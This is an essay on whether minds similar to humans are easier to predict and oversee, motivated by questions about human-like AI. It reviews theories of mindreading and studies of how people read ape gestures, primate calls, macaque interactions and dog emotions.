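# Does cognitive similarity to humans make a mind easier to predict and oversee?

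## How one mind predicts another, and what similarity could add

People spend much of their lives working out what others believe, want and are about to do. Psychologists call this ability mindreading or theory of mind, and humans use it on one another with great success. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), anyone who knows that Steve wants a banana, and that he thinks the only ones left are at the grocery store, can explain why he has just gone out and can meet him there. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that, because humans predict one another so well, an AI modeled on the human brain should be easier to predict, and so easier to control, than other kinds of AI.

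Similarity to humans might make a mind easier to predict because someone who shares another person's perception, memory and motives already has a working model of that person in their own head, but has no such model of a machine that works on other principles. A familiar mind may also fail in familiar ways, so its overseers would know where to look for trouble. Nobody can yet test this on an AI that copies a human brain, but animals allow a partial test. Apes are close relatives with brains much like ours. Crows and jays do some of the same things with a differently organised brain, and octopus nervous systems evolved almost entirely separately from those of vertebrates. If likeness to humans makes a mind predictable, people should predict apes best and octopuses worst.

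### What "similar" can mean

A mind "like ours" may be similar to a human mind in any of four ways. The first is shared ancestry, which biologists express as phylogenetic distance, or how long ago two species last had a common ancestor. The second is architecture, that is, how a mind is built (its parts, their wiring and its learning rules) rather than what it can do. The third is body and senses. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) contrasts apes, whose senses are essentially the same as a human's, with the star-nosed mole, which feels its way through mud with 22 tentacles around its nostrils. The fourth is function, meaning that the two minds do the same job or solve the same problem, however they are built.

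A chimpanzee resembles a human in all four respects, which makes it a poor case for finding out which of them matters. Other animals resemble humans in some respects but not others. Octopus eyes have the same general design as human eyes, although the two lineages evolved it separately (convergent evolution), but the octopus brain has no part-by-part correspondence with a human one.

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, although the estimates collected in *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* run as high as 10.6 million. Humans and dogs last shared an ancestor roughly 90 million years ago. For humans and birds, *The Making of Calibration Sausage Exemplified by Recalibrating the Transcriptomic Timetree* argues for at least 318 million years, based on the age of an early fossil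 reptile. Clawed footprints from Australia, described in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, have since moved the likely date back to around 355 to 360 million. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about a hundred times as far back as the chimpanzee split. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, dates it to about 600 million years ago and says it may have been a small flattened worm.

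People's sense of which animals they understand closely follows these dates. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) reports an online survey of 3,500 people that used photographs of 52 species, from mammals to plants. One group saw pairs of pictures and chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand. The probability of choosing a given species ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12. It fell steadily with the time since that species' lineage split from the human one, and levelled off at around 611 million years, close to when the octopus lineage split from ours. But the survey measured only people's feeling of understanding, and did not test whether that feeling was accurate or require them to predict anything.

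### Four ways to guess where a hungry animal will look

Where will a hungry animal look for food if it fed at a certain spot a quarter of an hour ago? *Taking an insect-inspired approach to bird navigation* (Pritchard and Healy, 2018) describes a wild hummingbird in this situation. The bird had drunk sugar water from an artificial flower in a meadow in Alberta. When it came back, the flower looked the same and was in plain view, but it stood one metre from its old place.

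The most natural answer is that people predict another mind by simulating it, which means imagining themselves in its place and seeing what they would do. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986 that people understand one another largely in this way, and Alvin Goldman became the idea's most prominent defender. On their account, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's aims and beliefs, deciding what she would do, and expecting the opponent to do the same. She doesn't need to know how decisions come about, because she can use her own ability to make them.

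The rival view is called theory-theory. Its supporters think people have a largely unconscious stock of psychological rules, for instance that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, as in theory-theory, or build a model and try it out, as in simulation, where the model is the predictor's own mind.

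The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that simulation was really a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, the answer he imagines depends on what he knows about bridges. Heal and Goldman agreed that a predictor who differs radically from the target, as a person does from a bridge, needs a theory. But they replied that a predictor who resembles the target in the relevant respects can run a similar process and attribute the result to it. This dependence on likeness is the best philosophical support available for the idea that human-like minds are easier to predict.

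To predict a mind by simulating it, the simulator has to match the target's process, the way that beliefs and aims lead to decisions. Quite different hardware can sometimes carry out the same process, as when a brain and a computer both work out the grammar of a sentence. Similar architecture is perhaps the surest way to get a matching process, but it may not be the only one. Frank Jackson objected that a simulator must also assume that the target is similar, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. Defenders answer that the similarity only has to exist, just as salt dissolves in water without a theory of chemistry. That may be right about how simulation works, but an overseer still has to decide when to trust a simulation, and cannot learn from the simulation itself whether the similarity holds.

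Imagining what a person would do gives the wrong prediction for the hummingbird. A hungry person who came back to a table and saw that the plate had moved a metre to the left would step over and eat. The hummingbird flew to where the flower had been, hovered, turned its whole body to scan the scene, and after a few seconds left to feed elsewhere.

Dennett's own method requires much less resemblance. Under the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) sets out in *True Believers*, the predictor treats the target as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and which desires, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett thinks that this works on people "almost all the time", on most other mammals most of the time, and also on birds, fish, chess computers and even clams. His *Precis of the intentional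 stance* (1988) counts anything predictable in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The predictor does need to know the target's goals and what it has had the chance to learn. Dennett's rule is to credit the target with every relevant truth that its experience has made available, which would seem to include the location of a flower in full view. So this method, too, wrongly predicts that the hummingbird will go to the flower. The predictor could correct this by supposing that the bird believes the food is still in the old place, but only someone who already knew how hummingbirds search would think of that.

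Such a person could skip the reasoning and rely on learned regularities. Every year, people who put their garden feeders out late report that hummingbirds hover where the feeder hung the previous summer. In experiments too, hummingbirds rely more on a flower's location than on its appearance, and *Applying movement ecology models to comparative cognition experiments* finds that they remember the location after a single visit. A person who has watched this happen can predict it the next time without any insight into what the bird experiences. The method requires only experience with the target, but its predictions become doubtful in situations unlike those in which people have watched the target.

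Knowledge of an animal's way of life can sometimes stand in for that experience. Burke (2014), in *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?*, reports on regent honeyeaters, Australian birds that feed on nectar. They learned much more easily to avoid a feeder where they had just found nectar than to return to it, which makes sense because a visit empties a flower. Because flowers refill, Burke's group expected the preference to reverse after a long delay, and it did, in birds born and reared in captivity that had never encountered a wild flower. Noisy miners, a related species that also eats insects, showed the bias towards avoidance when the reward was nectar but not when it was an invertebrate. Burke argues that no general theory of memory would have yielded these predictions, which came from asking what function the bird's memory serves.

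Another way to predict behavior is to measure an internal signal directly. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, Zheng, Hwaun and colleagues (2021) recorded from place cells, neurons whose firing corresponds to particular locations, in four rats. A marker showed each rat where on a circular track to stop for food. The experimenters then removed the marker, and 30 seconds later the rat had to find the spot from memory. As a rat ran, its place cells fired in rapid sequences that traced the path ahead, and these sequences covered longer stretches of track on correct trials. During rest periods on correct trials, but not on failed ones, the cells also tended to replay routes ending at the right location. The rats ran at the same speed and waited equally long before setting off on both kinds of trial, so an observer would have had little basis for predicting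 the result. The difference in the sequences was a small average over about 2,800 of them, which is far from enough to forecast a single run. Still, the method requires only a readable signal and a way to decode it, not any similarity between the researchers and the rats. The researchers checked their decoding against earlier recordings from the same animals.

### What oversight asks for

Oversight means noticing what a mind is about to do or has done, judging it accurately, and being able to correct it. An overseer has to predict when the mind will succeed and when and how it will go wrong, and also has to read its current state and change what it does.

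Anyone who knows a competent agent's goal can expect the agent to reach it, and the intentional stance needs little more than that. Dennett acknowledges that errors are harder to predict. His predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards, and he leaves the problems that irrationality raises for another occasion. Simulation might help here in a way that reasoning about a rational agent cannot. People who use their own mind as the model also use its faults, so they could foresee a mistake because they would make it themselves. If similar architecture has an advantage of its own, it is most likely to be in predicting errors.

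Defenders of simulation disagree about how far that goes. Heal confines simulation to transitions that make rational sense, such as the step from wanting sushi to phoning the sushi restaurant. To predict how a drug will affect someone's thinking, she says, one needs information about the drug, and predicting some errors may likewise require information about their causes. People who simulate others also tend not to set aside their own knowledge and preferences when they should, and so attribute to others what they themselves would think. They have little reason to check for this mistake when the target seems familiar.

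Correcting a mind's behaviour takes more than predicting it, as de Waal's stories about chimpanzees show. Georgia, an adult female at the Yerkes primate centre, liked to fill her mouth with water, mingle innocently with the group until visitors came close, and then spray them. De Waal once saw her coming, pointed a finger at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back and swallowed the water. Heini Hediger, a Swiss zoo biologist, also knew what was coming from another ape and watched its every move, but he still got drenched. De Waal thinks Georgia stopped because she sensed that he knew what she was up to. If he is right, his success depended as much on her ability to read him as on his ability to read her.

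### Two opposite mistakes about animals

People simulate other minds so easily that they do it where they should not. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to animals or things on weak evidence. Someone new to primates may think a grinning rhesus monkey is happy, but rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when they feel intimidated. Likewise, a chimpanzee that runs at another with loud grunts may seem to be attacking, but it is often about to embrace the other. Both animals have faces and voices enough like ours that people interpret them as they would a human's, and the interpretation is nearly the opposite of the truth. De Waal still supports comparing animals with humans, but he recommends an "informed anthropomorphism", in which likeness to humans suggests a hypothesis and knowledge of the species is used to test it.

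Psychologists have traditionally guarded against this mistake with Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one would account for it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set it out in 1894. His dog, for example, could open a garden gate, which looked like an understanding of latches, but Morgan had seen it first lift the latch with its head by accident and then learn to repeat the move. Many psychologists now read the canon as a preference for simple explanations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Morgan himself warned against treating simplicity as a test of truth, and that simplicity can support opposite conclusions. A chimpanzee that only associates events has fewer mental processes than one that also grasps causes. But if humans grasp causes, the assumption that chimpanzees, their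 close relatives, do too may require fewer evolutionary changes.

De Waal relies on the second kind of simplicity. He argues that when two closely related species act alike, their mental processes are probably alike too, and he calls the mistake of denying this anthropodenial. His example is Binti Jua, a gorilla who in 1996 picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure at a Chicago zoo, cradled him and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed her behavior to confused maternal instinct. The public was astonished, but people who worked with gorillas were not, and the Swiss gorilla expert Jörg Hess remarked that only those who knew nothing about gorillas could find it sensational. De Waal tells the story as evidence of a shared inner life. It is at least as good evidence that experience with gorillas helps people predict them, since the experts and the astonished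 public were equally closely related to her.

Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, use "anthropectomy" to mean wrongly denying that an animal has a trait. Psychologists tend to prefer missing a real finding to reporting a false one, but Andrews and Huss argue that this is no good reason to fear anthropectomy less than anthropomorphism. Precautions against bias can also have drawbacks. Andrews (2020) reports in *How to Study Animal Minds* that one of the field's rules is not to form relationships with the animals, which must cut researchers off from some of the familiarity that Hess had.

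A subtler form of the denial is to judge animals against an exaggerated picture of what people normally do, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. His main case is the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Chimpanzees respond suitably to what a rival can see when they are competing, but mostly fail when the task is cooperative. Sceptics reply that real understanding would have to be abstract and carry over between settings, although one leading sceptic concedes that people seldom reason that way in everyday dealings. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner later made the same complaint about comparisons between neural networks and people. The remedy is to measure how well people actually perform.

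Which mistake is worse depends on its consequences. Buckner gives the example of a low-ranking animal that flees at the faintest sign of anger in a dominant one. It will often flee unnecessarily, but it may still be right to do so because missing a single warning could kill it. Similarly, an overseer who credits a mind with too much takes some unnecessary precautions, but one who credits it with too little may be caught unprepared, as Hediger was.

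### What would count for architecture, and what for function

Any accuracy figure needs to be compared with chance, the score that guessing would give. Sixty per cent is weak when there are two possible answers and strong when there are ten.

The view that similar brain architecture makes a mind easier to predict would gain support if untrained people predicted animals with human-like brains better than animals with differently organised brains, at the same task and with the same amount of experience. Success with apes alone would not show this, because apes also resemble humans in their ancestry, faces, hands and senses. Predictions of mistakes should be the strongest evidence, because assuming that a competent animal acts rationally already predicts much of what it gets right. If people had an advantage only in predicting mistakes, and that advantage shrank as brains became less alike,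 it would be hard to explain by anything other than similar architecture.

If people instead found a crow as predictable as an ape once they knew what it wanted and what problem it faced, that would favour function. The gain in predictability might still be narrow. Literary Hub's *How Animal Intelligence Helps Us Speculate About the Alien Mind* says that intelligent aliens should think much as humans do if intelligence is one general ability, but that there is less reason to expect this if intelligence is a collection of solutions to particular problems. The honeyeater example suggests that the details of the problem matter a great deal, even whether the food is nectar or an insect.

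It is also possible that neither matters much. If experienced observers predict every species well and newcomers do badly even with close relatives, then accurate prediction depends on familiarity, and people would still have to learn to predict AIs with human-like designs case by case. And if the best forecasts come from electrodes, an overseer should want a mind that gives a signal people can read, wherever its design came from.

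## Chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques: what untrained people can read

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, but few people have worked with them, so the public's understanding of them depends little on practice. Researchers have tested that understanding mainly by asking people what an ape wants when it gestures and how it feels when it calls.

### Ten gestures and four possible answers

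Wild chimpanzees and bonobos use gestures to ask one another for things. An ape that wants grooming may scratch itself loudly and with exaggerated movements, and a young bonobo that wants a ride reaches up towards its mother. Researchers work out what a gesture means by watching for the response that makes the animal stop gesturing. If an ape keeps scratching until its companion begins to groom it, they conclude the scratch meant "groom me".

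Graham and Hobaiter (2023), in *Towards a great ape dictionary*, tested ten of these gestures on the public in an online game in the summer and autumn of 2017. They chose the most common gestures whose meaning they had already established in both species. Each player watched ten clips of chimpanzees and ten of bonobos, with everything before and after the gesture cut out. Each clip played once at normal speed and once in slow motion, next to a simple drawing of the movement, and players could replay it as often as they liked. They picked one of four meanings, such as "groom me", "climb on my back" or "move away from me". A random half of the players also read one line describing the situation.

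Graham and Hobaiter analysed results from 5,656 of the 17,751 people who took part. They excluded anyone who had worked with primates, had played before or was under 16, and the many who did not finish. Players chose correctly 52.1 per cent of the time from the video alone and 57.3 per cent of the time with the line of context, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They beat chance on nine of the ten gestures. The context made surprisingly little difference, and its benefit fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057) once the analysis allowed for variation among players, gestures and clips.

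The exception was "object shake", which apes use to invite sex, to ask for grooming and to send another ape away. It was one of five gestures with more than one regular meaning. For these, the four options included two of the gesture's real meanings, and the right answer was whatever the ape in that clip went on to obtain. A player who knew both meanings and guessed between them would score 50 per cent, so beating the 25 per cent expected by chance is less impressive here. But for two of the five gestures, players chose the right meaning more often than chance and the other real meaning no more often than chance. They seem to have picked up something from the particular performance as well as from the type of gesture.

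Graham and Hobaiter could not remove all the context from the clips, which may have helped players guess some of the meanings. In some examples of "mouth stroke", a request for food, the food was visible. They also drew most of the wrong answers at random from a list of eleven meanings, so players could presumably rule some out easily. Even so, people with no experience of working with primates understood about half of what these apes were asking for.

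### Why strangers can follow ape gestures

Graham and Hobaiter suggested that humans may still understand a gesture system that their common ancestor with chimpanzees and bonobos used. Perlman (2026), in *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?*, describes a study that gives this some support. Two-year-olds in Germany and Uganda used 52 gestures, and other apes use all but two of them. Apes make only about 12 per cent of the thousand or more gestures that their bodies would allow, so such a large overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

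But Graham and Hobaiter acknowledged that their experiment could not distinguish inheritance from two other explanations. Humans and apes have similar bodies and social goals and a good deal of general intelligence, which might be enough for one to work out what the other wants. Or the gestures may look like the actions the apes are requesting.

Graham has since moved towards these alternatives. In *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024) argue that natural selection need not have shaped the gestures for communication. In their view, an ape "recruits" part of an action that its companions already know and uses it as a gesture. A young bonobo reaching up to its mother is making the first movement of climbing onto her. A begging chimpanzee holds its hand near another's mouth, where it would need to be to take the food. Anyone with a similar body and similar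 everyday goals can see what the gesture is for, including a human who has never watched apes.

This explanation also fits the one failure, since shaking an object doesn't look much like grooming, sex or another ape walking away. But the gesture's several uses may also have confused players, so the failure doesn't show that the explanation is right. Graham and colleagues list observations that would help test it. Their account predicts that if a group of apes adopts a new behaviour, any gesture that develops from it should resemble the behaviour, and that apes familiar with the behaviour should understand the gesture without practice.

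Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation for people's success with ape gestures, because apes would then understand human gestures equally well, and they do not. Perlman reports an experiment in which an adult mimed how to open a piece of apparatus. Two-year-olds, and especially three-year-olds, made some use of the hint, but apes did not. He thinks such laboratory tasks lack the shared history and familiar setting that help apes understand one another. Graham and colleagues suspect that apes pay little attention to human hand movements and may overlook even an obvious likeness if it has nothing to do with their social lives. Whichever is right, people probably succeed with ape gestures partly because they tend to look for meaning in what others do, whether or not those others are human-like.

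A shared inherited repertoire would presumably depend on shared brain machinery, so it would be evidence that similar brain architecture helped people read apes. The recruitment account requires only that humans and apes move in similar ways and want similar things. The 2023 experiment is compatible with both explanations, so it is good evidence that people can read apes but weak evidence that similar brains are the reason.

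### Equally close relatives with different voices

Bonobos and chimpanzees are equally related to humans but sound different, so their calls can help test whether people understand other primates' calls because of shared ancestry or because the calls resemble human ones. Bonobos have a shorter larynx than chimpanzees, and their calls can be up to an octave higher. People should understand both species equally well if ancestry explains their understanding, but should do better with whichever species sounds more human if they rely on resemblance.

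Debracque, Slocombe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations*, played 96 calls to 68 volunteers in Geneva, 24 each from humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques. All were cut to three-quarters of a second. Each set contained threats, distress calls and friendly sounds. For the animals, these were an attacker's barks, a victim's screams and grunts over food. Actors recorded the human versions. In one task, listeners chose which of the three kinds each call was, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. In an easier task, they judged whether a call was of a given kind, such as a threat, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

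The researchers also measured how human each call sounded. From 88 features of pitch, loudness and tone, they discarded those that largely duplicated others and kept 16 that helped to tell the species apart. They then used these to calculate each call's Mahalanobis distance from the average human call. This measure accounts for how features vary together and gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Macaque threats and screams were further from human sounds than those of either ape. Chimpanzees were closer to humans than bonobos were only in their friendly calls, while the two apes' threat and distress calls were about equally far from human ones.

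In the three-way task, listeners recognised all three kinds of human and chimpanzee call more often than chance. They also recognised bonobo distress and friendly calls, but not bonobo threats or any kind of macaque call. Recognition of distress and friendly calls followed ancestry, with humans easiest, the two apes level with each other and macaques hardest. Ancestry cannot explain why listeners recognised chimpanzee threats but not bonobo threats, because the two apes are equally related to humans. Measured acoustic distance does not explain it either, because bonobo threats were no further from human ones than chimpanzee threats were.

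In the easier task, which required only a yes-or-no choice, people could pick out macaque distress and friendly calls. They also did better with macaque threats than with bonobo threats, although macaques are much more distant relatives of humans. Debracque and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not clearly support either ancestry or acoustic similarity as the explanation for people's performance.

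People probably misread bonobo threats because they apply a rule that works for many mammals but not for this close relative of humans. *Human Novelty Response to Emotional Animal Vocalizations* describes the rule, a pattern that the ornithologist Eugene Morton found in the calls of mammals and birds. In mammals, low, harsh sounds tend to go with aggression, and high, pure ones with fear or friendliness. Bonobos threaten in a high voice, and listeners often took their threats for friendly calls. When the Geneva group later repeated the test, people scored significantly below chance on bonobo threats, which means they consistently misread the calls.

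This makes it likely that resemblance matters in the particular features people listen for, rather than overall. The 16-feature measure may have given pitch less weight than the human ear does. Participants' most frequent comment about the bonobo calls was that they sounded unusual. Results on gestures also support this. Graham and Hobaiter's players did about equally well with chimpanzee and bonobo gestures, and the two species have similar bodies but different voices.

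### Recognising the species and recognising the mood

Two brain-imaging experiments by members of the same Geneva group seem to disagree about macaques. In *Frontal mechanisms underlying primate calls recognition by humans*, Ceravolo, Debracque and colleagues (2023) played 72 calls to 23 people in a scanner. People identified macaque calls more often than chance, and about as well as chimpanzee calls, but could not reliably identify bonobo calls. The researchers had expected them to do best with human calls, followed by chimpanzee, bonobo and macaque calls. Listeners confused bonobos with macaques slightly more often than with chimpanzees. The researchers took this as a sign that people may rely more on how a call sounds than on how closely the caller is related to humans.

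Debracque, Ceravolo and colleagues (2025), in *Categorization and discrimination of human and non-human primate affective vocalizations*, gave more weight to ancestry. They used light sensors in a headband to measure blood flow at the front of people's brains during the same two tasks as in the 2023 listening experiment. In the three-way task, people again failed with all the macaque calls and did better overall with the ape calls.

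In the scanner experiment, however, people had to name the species, while in the headband experiment they had to name the emotion. People may learn to recognise a macaque without knowing whether it is angry, just as someone can recognise Finnish without understanding a word. Recognising emotion matters more for oversight, and it was indeed harder with macaques than with chimpanzees. But the 2025 result adds less support than a new experiment would, because it used the same calls as the 2023 listening test and its comparisons with chance came from only 20 people.

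The brain measurements do little to decide between the explanations. Ceravolo and colleagues found that chimpanzee calls activated areas very similar to those that human voices activated, and that correctly identifying a chimpanzee was associated with extra activity in one part of the left frontal lobe. This suggests that listeners process chimpanzee calls somewhat as they process human ones, but not whether the cause is shared inheritance or similar sound. The bonobo results show that a species can easily be closely related to us without sounding like us.

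Other experiments disagree on whether people understand chimpanzee calls at all. Debracque and colleagues mention work in which listeners failed to recognise the emotion in chimpanzee calls, which the researchers attributed to listeners being much less familiar with chimpanzees than with dogs or other humans. They also mention a study by Linnankoski and colleagues in which adults and even young children could classify most kinds of macaque call. Results seem to depend on the number of choices, the type of question and the particular recordings, and no one can yet reliably rank primates by how well people understand their voices.

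### Cues that are older than the primates

People can pick up some of the same information from the calls of apes and of animals much more distantly related to us. Filippi and colleagues (2017) reported in *Humans recognize emotional arousal in vocalizations across all classes of terrestrial vertebrates* that people can tell how worked up an amphibian, reptile, bird or mammal is from its calls. Their evidence included calls that Barbary macaques made in unpleasant situations.

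The reason is probably physical. According to *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, strong emotion tenses the muscles of the vocal folds, which then vibrate faster and raise the pitch of the voice. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* adds that the ways vertebrates produce sound and physically respond to stress have changed little during evolution. A listener who associates a rising, strained voice with excitement will therefore often be right about a frog or a bird, even though its brain is organised quite differently from a human's.

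People can sometimes tell pleasant from unpleasant emotions in distant relatives too. Rats make calls too high for humans to hear, so Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, lowered the pitch until people could hear them. Listeners correctly judged whether the emotion was positive or negative, although their success depended somewhat on how much the pitch was lowered. People's success with chimpanzee calls therefore need not depend on close kinship or on a large, ape-like brain.

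Hearing that an animal is excited is of limited use for predicting what it will do. It may attack or run away, and a chimpanzee's keeper most needs to know which, because the animal can badly injure them. People also misjudge excitement when they compare species whose normal voices differ. Ceravolo and colleagues cite a study by Kelly's group in which people judged the cries of bonobo infants to be more distressed than those of human or chimpanzee infants. The bonobo cries were higher pitched, and listeners apparently mistook the species' ordinary voice for a sign of strong feeling.

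### From reading a signal to predicting an act

Choosing a signal's meaning from a short list is easier than predicting what an animal will do next. The gesture experiment comes closer to prediction than the listening tests do, because the right answer was the other ape's response, which the clip did not show. But every clip showed a gesture that went on to succeed, so players never had to predict whether the other ape would cooperate, or what the gesturing ape would do if the other refused.

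Signals are also the easiest part of an animal's behaviour to read, because animals gesture in order to be understood. But de Waal's chimpanzee Georgia tried to give no signal when she hid a mouthful of water until visitors came within range. None of these experiments tested whether people could predict an ape's mistakes, where a similar brain should help most.

In two experiments with monkeys, people did have to make predictions. In *Experience has a limited effect on humans’ ability to predict the outcome*, Donnier, Kovács and colleagues (2020) showed 77 people clips of pairs of Barbary macaques, dogs or children. The clips lasted two to five seconds and stopped ten frames before the pair interacted. Viewers had to say whether the outcome would be aggressive, playful or neutral, so guessing would give 33 per cent. People who had never worked with primates correctly predicted 68 per cent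 of the aggressive macaque clips, 54 per cent of the playful ones and 79 per cent of the neutral ones. People without special experience of children scored between 65 and 68 per cent on the three kinds of child clip. On average, viewers without the relevant experience predicted macaques about as well as children.

This result fits poorly with the idea that people best predict the minds most like their own, but the comparison is inexact. The researchers picked the clips, and the monkey scenes may not have been as hard to judge as the scenes with children. The result does show that people can read macaques. People could make nothing of a macaque's voice in three-quarters of a second, but they did well when they could see a macaque's posture, companion and surroundings, although these macaques were of another species.

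*Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species* (Epperlein, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) compared prediction with recognition, using the same kind of clips. One group of 46 people predicted the outcome, and another group of 46 said what kind of scene they were watching. The two groups did about equally well overall, but not for every kind of scene. When little was happening between two monkeys, people recognised this more than 90 per cent of the time, but correctly predicted that nothing was about to happen only about 60 per cent of the time. Someone can therefore read a scene accurately and still be wrong about what follows. For playful monkeys, predictions fell just short of being significantly better than chance (p = 0.054).

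People who predicted one species well also tended to predict the others well. The link was strongest between predicting children and predicting monkeys, with a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. Epperlein and colleagues concluded that some people are good at predicting social encounters, whatever the species. Such people may be imagining themselves in the animal's place, or they may have learned rules about posture and approach that hold for many animals, and the correlation fits either explanation.

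Experience with primates helped people predict macaque outcomes. Donnier and colleagues included 14 people who had worked with primates, and they predicted between 76 and 86 per cent of the outcomes correctly, depending on the kind of scene. They did significantly better than people whose experience was with dogs or children. They were also more confident than people without primate experience, but across all participants, greater confidence about the macaques did not reliably go with greater accuracy.

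## Dogs: experience and breeding in place of kinship

The last common ancestor of humans and dogs lived about fifteen times as long ago as that of humans and chimpanzees. Yet dogs sleep in children's bedrooms, while zoo keepers who have known an adult chimpanzee for years generally keep a barrier between themselves and it. Kinship cannot explain the difference, but experience or breeding might. Many people grow up around dogs, and people have lived with dogs for at least 30,000 years and have long chosen which ones to breed. If experience matters, people who know dogs well should be better at reading their behavior, and if breeding matters, dogs should be fairly safe even for people who read it badly.

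### The fear that beginners miss

Wan, Bolger and Champagne (2012), in *Human Perception of Fear in Dogs Varies According to Experience with Dogs*, asked 2,163 people to watch silent clips of dogs in everyday situations and judge whether each dog was happy, fearful, angry, sad or neutral. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Eight dog-behaviour professionals had already labelled the clips, and the main analysis used the nine clips on which at least six of them agreed. Five of these showed happy dogs and four showed fearful ones.

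The probability of correctly recognising the happy dogs was between 0.90 and 0.93 in every group, from people who had never lived with a dog to people who had worked with dogs for ten years or more. For the frightened dogs, it was about 0.30 among people who had never lived with a dog and over 0.70 among professionals, with owners in between.

Mistaking a frightened dog for a happy one is worse than the reverse, because the person may well reach out to pat a dog that might bite. The opposite mistake only means missing a chance to pat a happy dog. People with little experience called a frightened dog happy or neutral 44 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the longest-serving professionals. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If nine in ten of the dogs a beginner meets are happy and the rest are frightened, the beginner will be right about 84 per cent of the time but still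 miss seven in ten of the frightened ones.

Because professionals decided the right answers, other professionals may have scored well partly because they describe dogs the same way. Wan and colleagues had no stress hormone measurements to check the labels against, although other research has linked several signs the panel mentioned, such as panting and a low tail, to stress. When they excluded anyone who had learned about dogs' body language from books, videos, lectures or a professional, experience still predicted who recognised fear among the remaining 630 people. The exact percentages are less certain, since they depend on only four clips.

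People seem to learn where to look with experience. The longest-serving professionals said they used an average of 3.7 of five listed features to judge the frightened dogs, compared with 2.6 for beginners. The largest difference was in the use of the ears. Someone imagining being the dog would be unlikely to think of ears, which humans barely move. Tails can also mislead beginners. Two of the four frightened dogs were wagging their tails. Siniscalchi, d'Ingeo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Communication in Dogs* that a loose wag signals friendliness or excitement, but a low, fast one usually signals nervousness. People seem to learn these cues fairly quickly, since professionals with less than ten years' experience did as well as those with more.

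### Growing up around dogs

Owning a dog may matter less for recognizing dogs' emotions than growing up in a society where dogs are part of the family. In *The ability to recognize dog emotions depends on the cultural milieu* (2019), Amici, Waterman and colleagues showed photographs of dog, chimpanzee and human faces to 89 adults and 77 children aged five or six. The adults were European dog owners and three groups without dogs: Europeans, Muslims who had moved to Europe from mainly Muslim countries, and Muslims in Morocco. The researchers chose these groups because traditional communities in Muslim countries often regard dogs as impure and rarely treat them as family members.

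Both non-Muslim European groups recognised dogs' emotions better than both Muslim groups did, whether or not they owned a dog. The Muslims who had moved to Europe still did worse after more than three years there. Among the children, upbringing made no clear difference, so the gap probably develops after the age of six. The non-Muslim Europeans also did better with the human faces, but all the faces were white actors'. The groups did not differ on chimpanzees, which Amici and colleagues took to mean that the Europeans were not simply better at reading animals. But everyone did rather badly with chimpanzees, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

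The comparison between species counts against kinship as the explanation. Adults and children recognised both anger and happiness better in dogs than in chimpanzees, and they recognised anger in dogs about as well as in humans. Some of this must reflect familiarity, since none of the adults had much experience with chimpanzees. But even the Moroccan children could recognise an angry dog. Amici and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved this ability while living alongside dogs, or may learn it very early. The dogs shown all had upright ears and short hair, which also helped by making their expressions easy to see.

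### How the scene changes what people see

When people judge a dog's mood, they may be judging the situation more than the dog. Holly Molinaro, an animal welfare scientist at Arizona State University, filmed her father's dog Oliver in pleasant situations such as play and unpleasant ones such as a scolding. Her team then showed the clips to 400 students. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* reports that students who saw the whole scene rated Oliver as happier in the pleasant situations. When the team replaced everything except Oliver with a black background, the students could not tell the two kinds of clip apart.

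The team then edited the clips for another 513 participants. For example, Oliver seemed to be looking at a toy when he had been looking at a vacuum cleaner. On average, participants rated him as happy if the situation looked pleasant and sad if it looked unpleasant, whatever he was doing. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, most participants thought they were judging his behaviour.

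Despite these results, people may be able to read some emotions in dogs. The researchers also inferred Oliver's feelings from the situation, filming him in situations they believed to be positive or negative (ASU News, *Think you understand your dog?*, 2025). If he behaved much the same in both, nobody could have told the clips apart from his behavior. Zsófia Virányi, who studies dog cognition in Vienna, told Science News that one dog cannot support general conclusions, and that floppy-eared dogs like Oliver are harder to read. Molinaro's supervisor, Clive Wynne, told the NZ Herald that people would probably have noticed intense terror and might do better with their own dogs.

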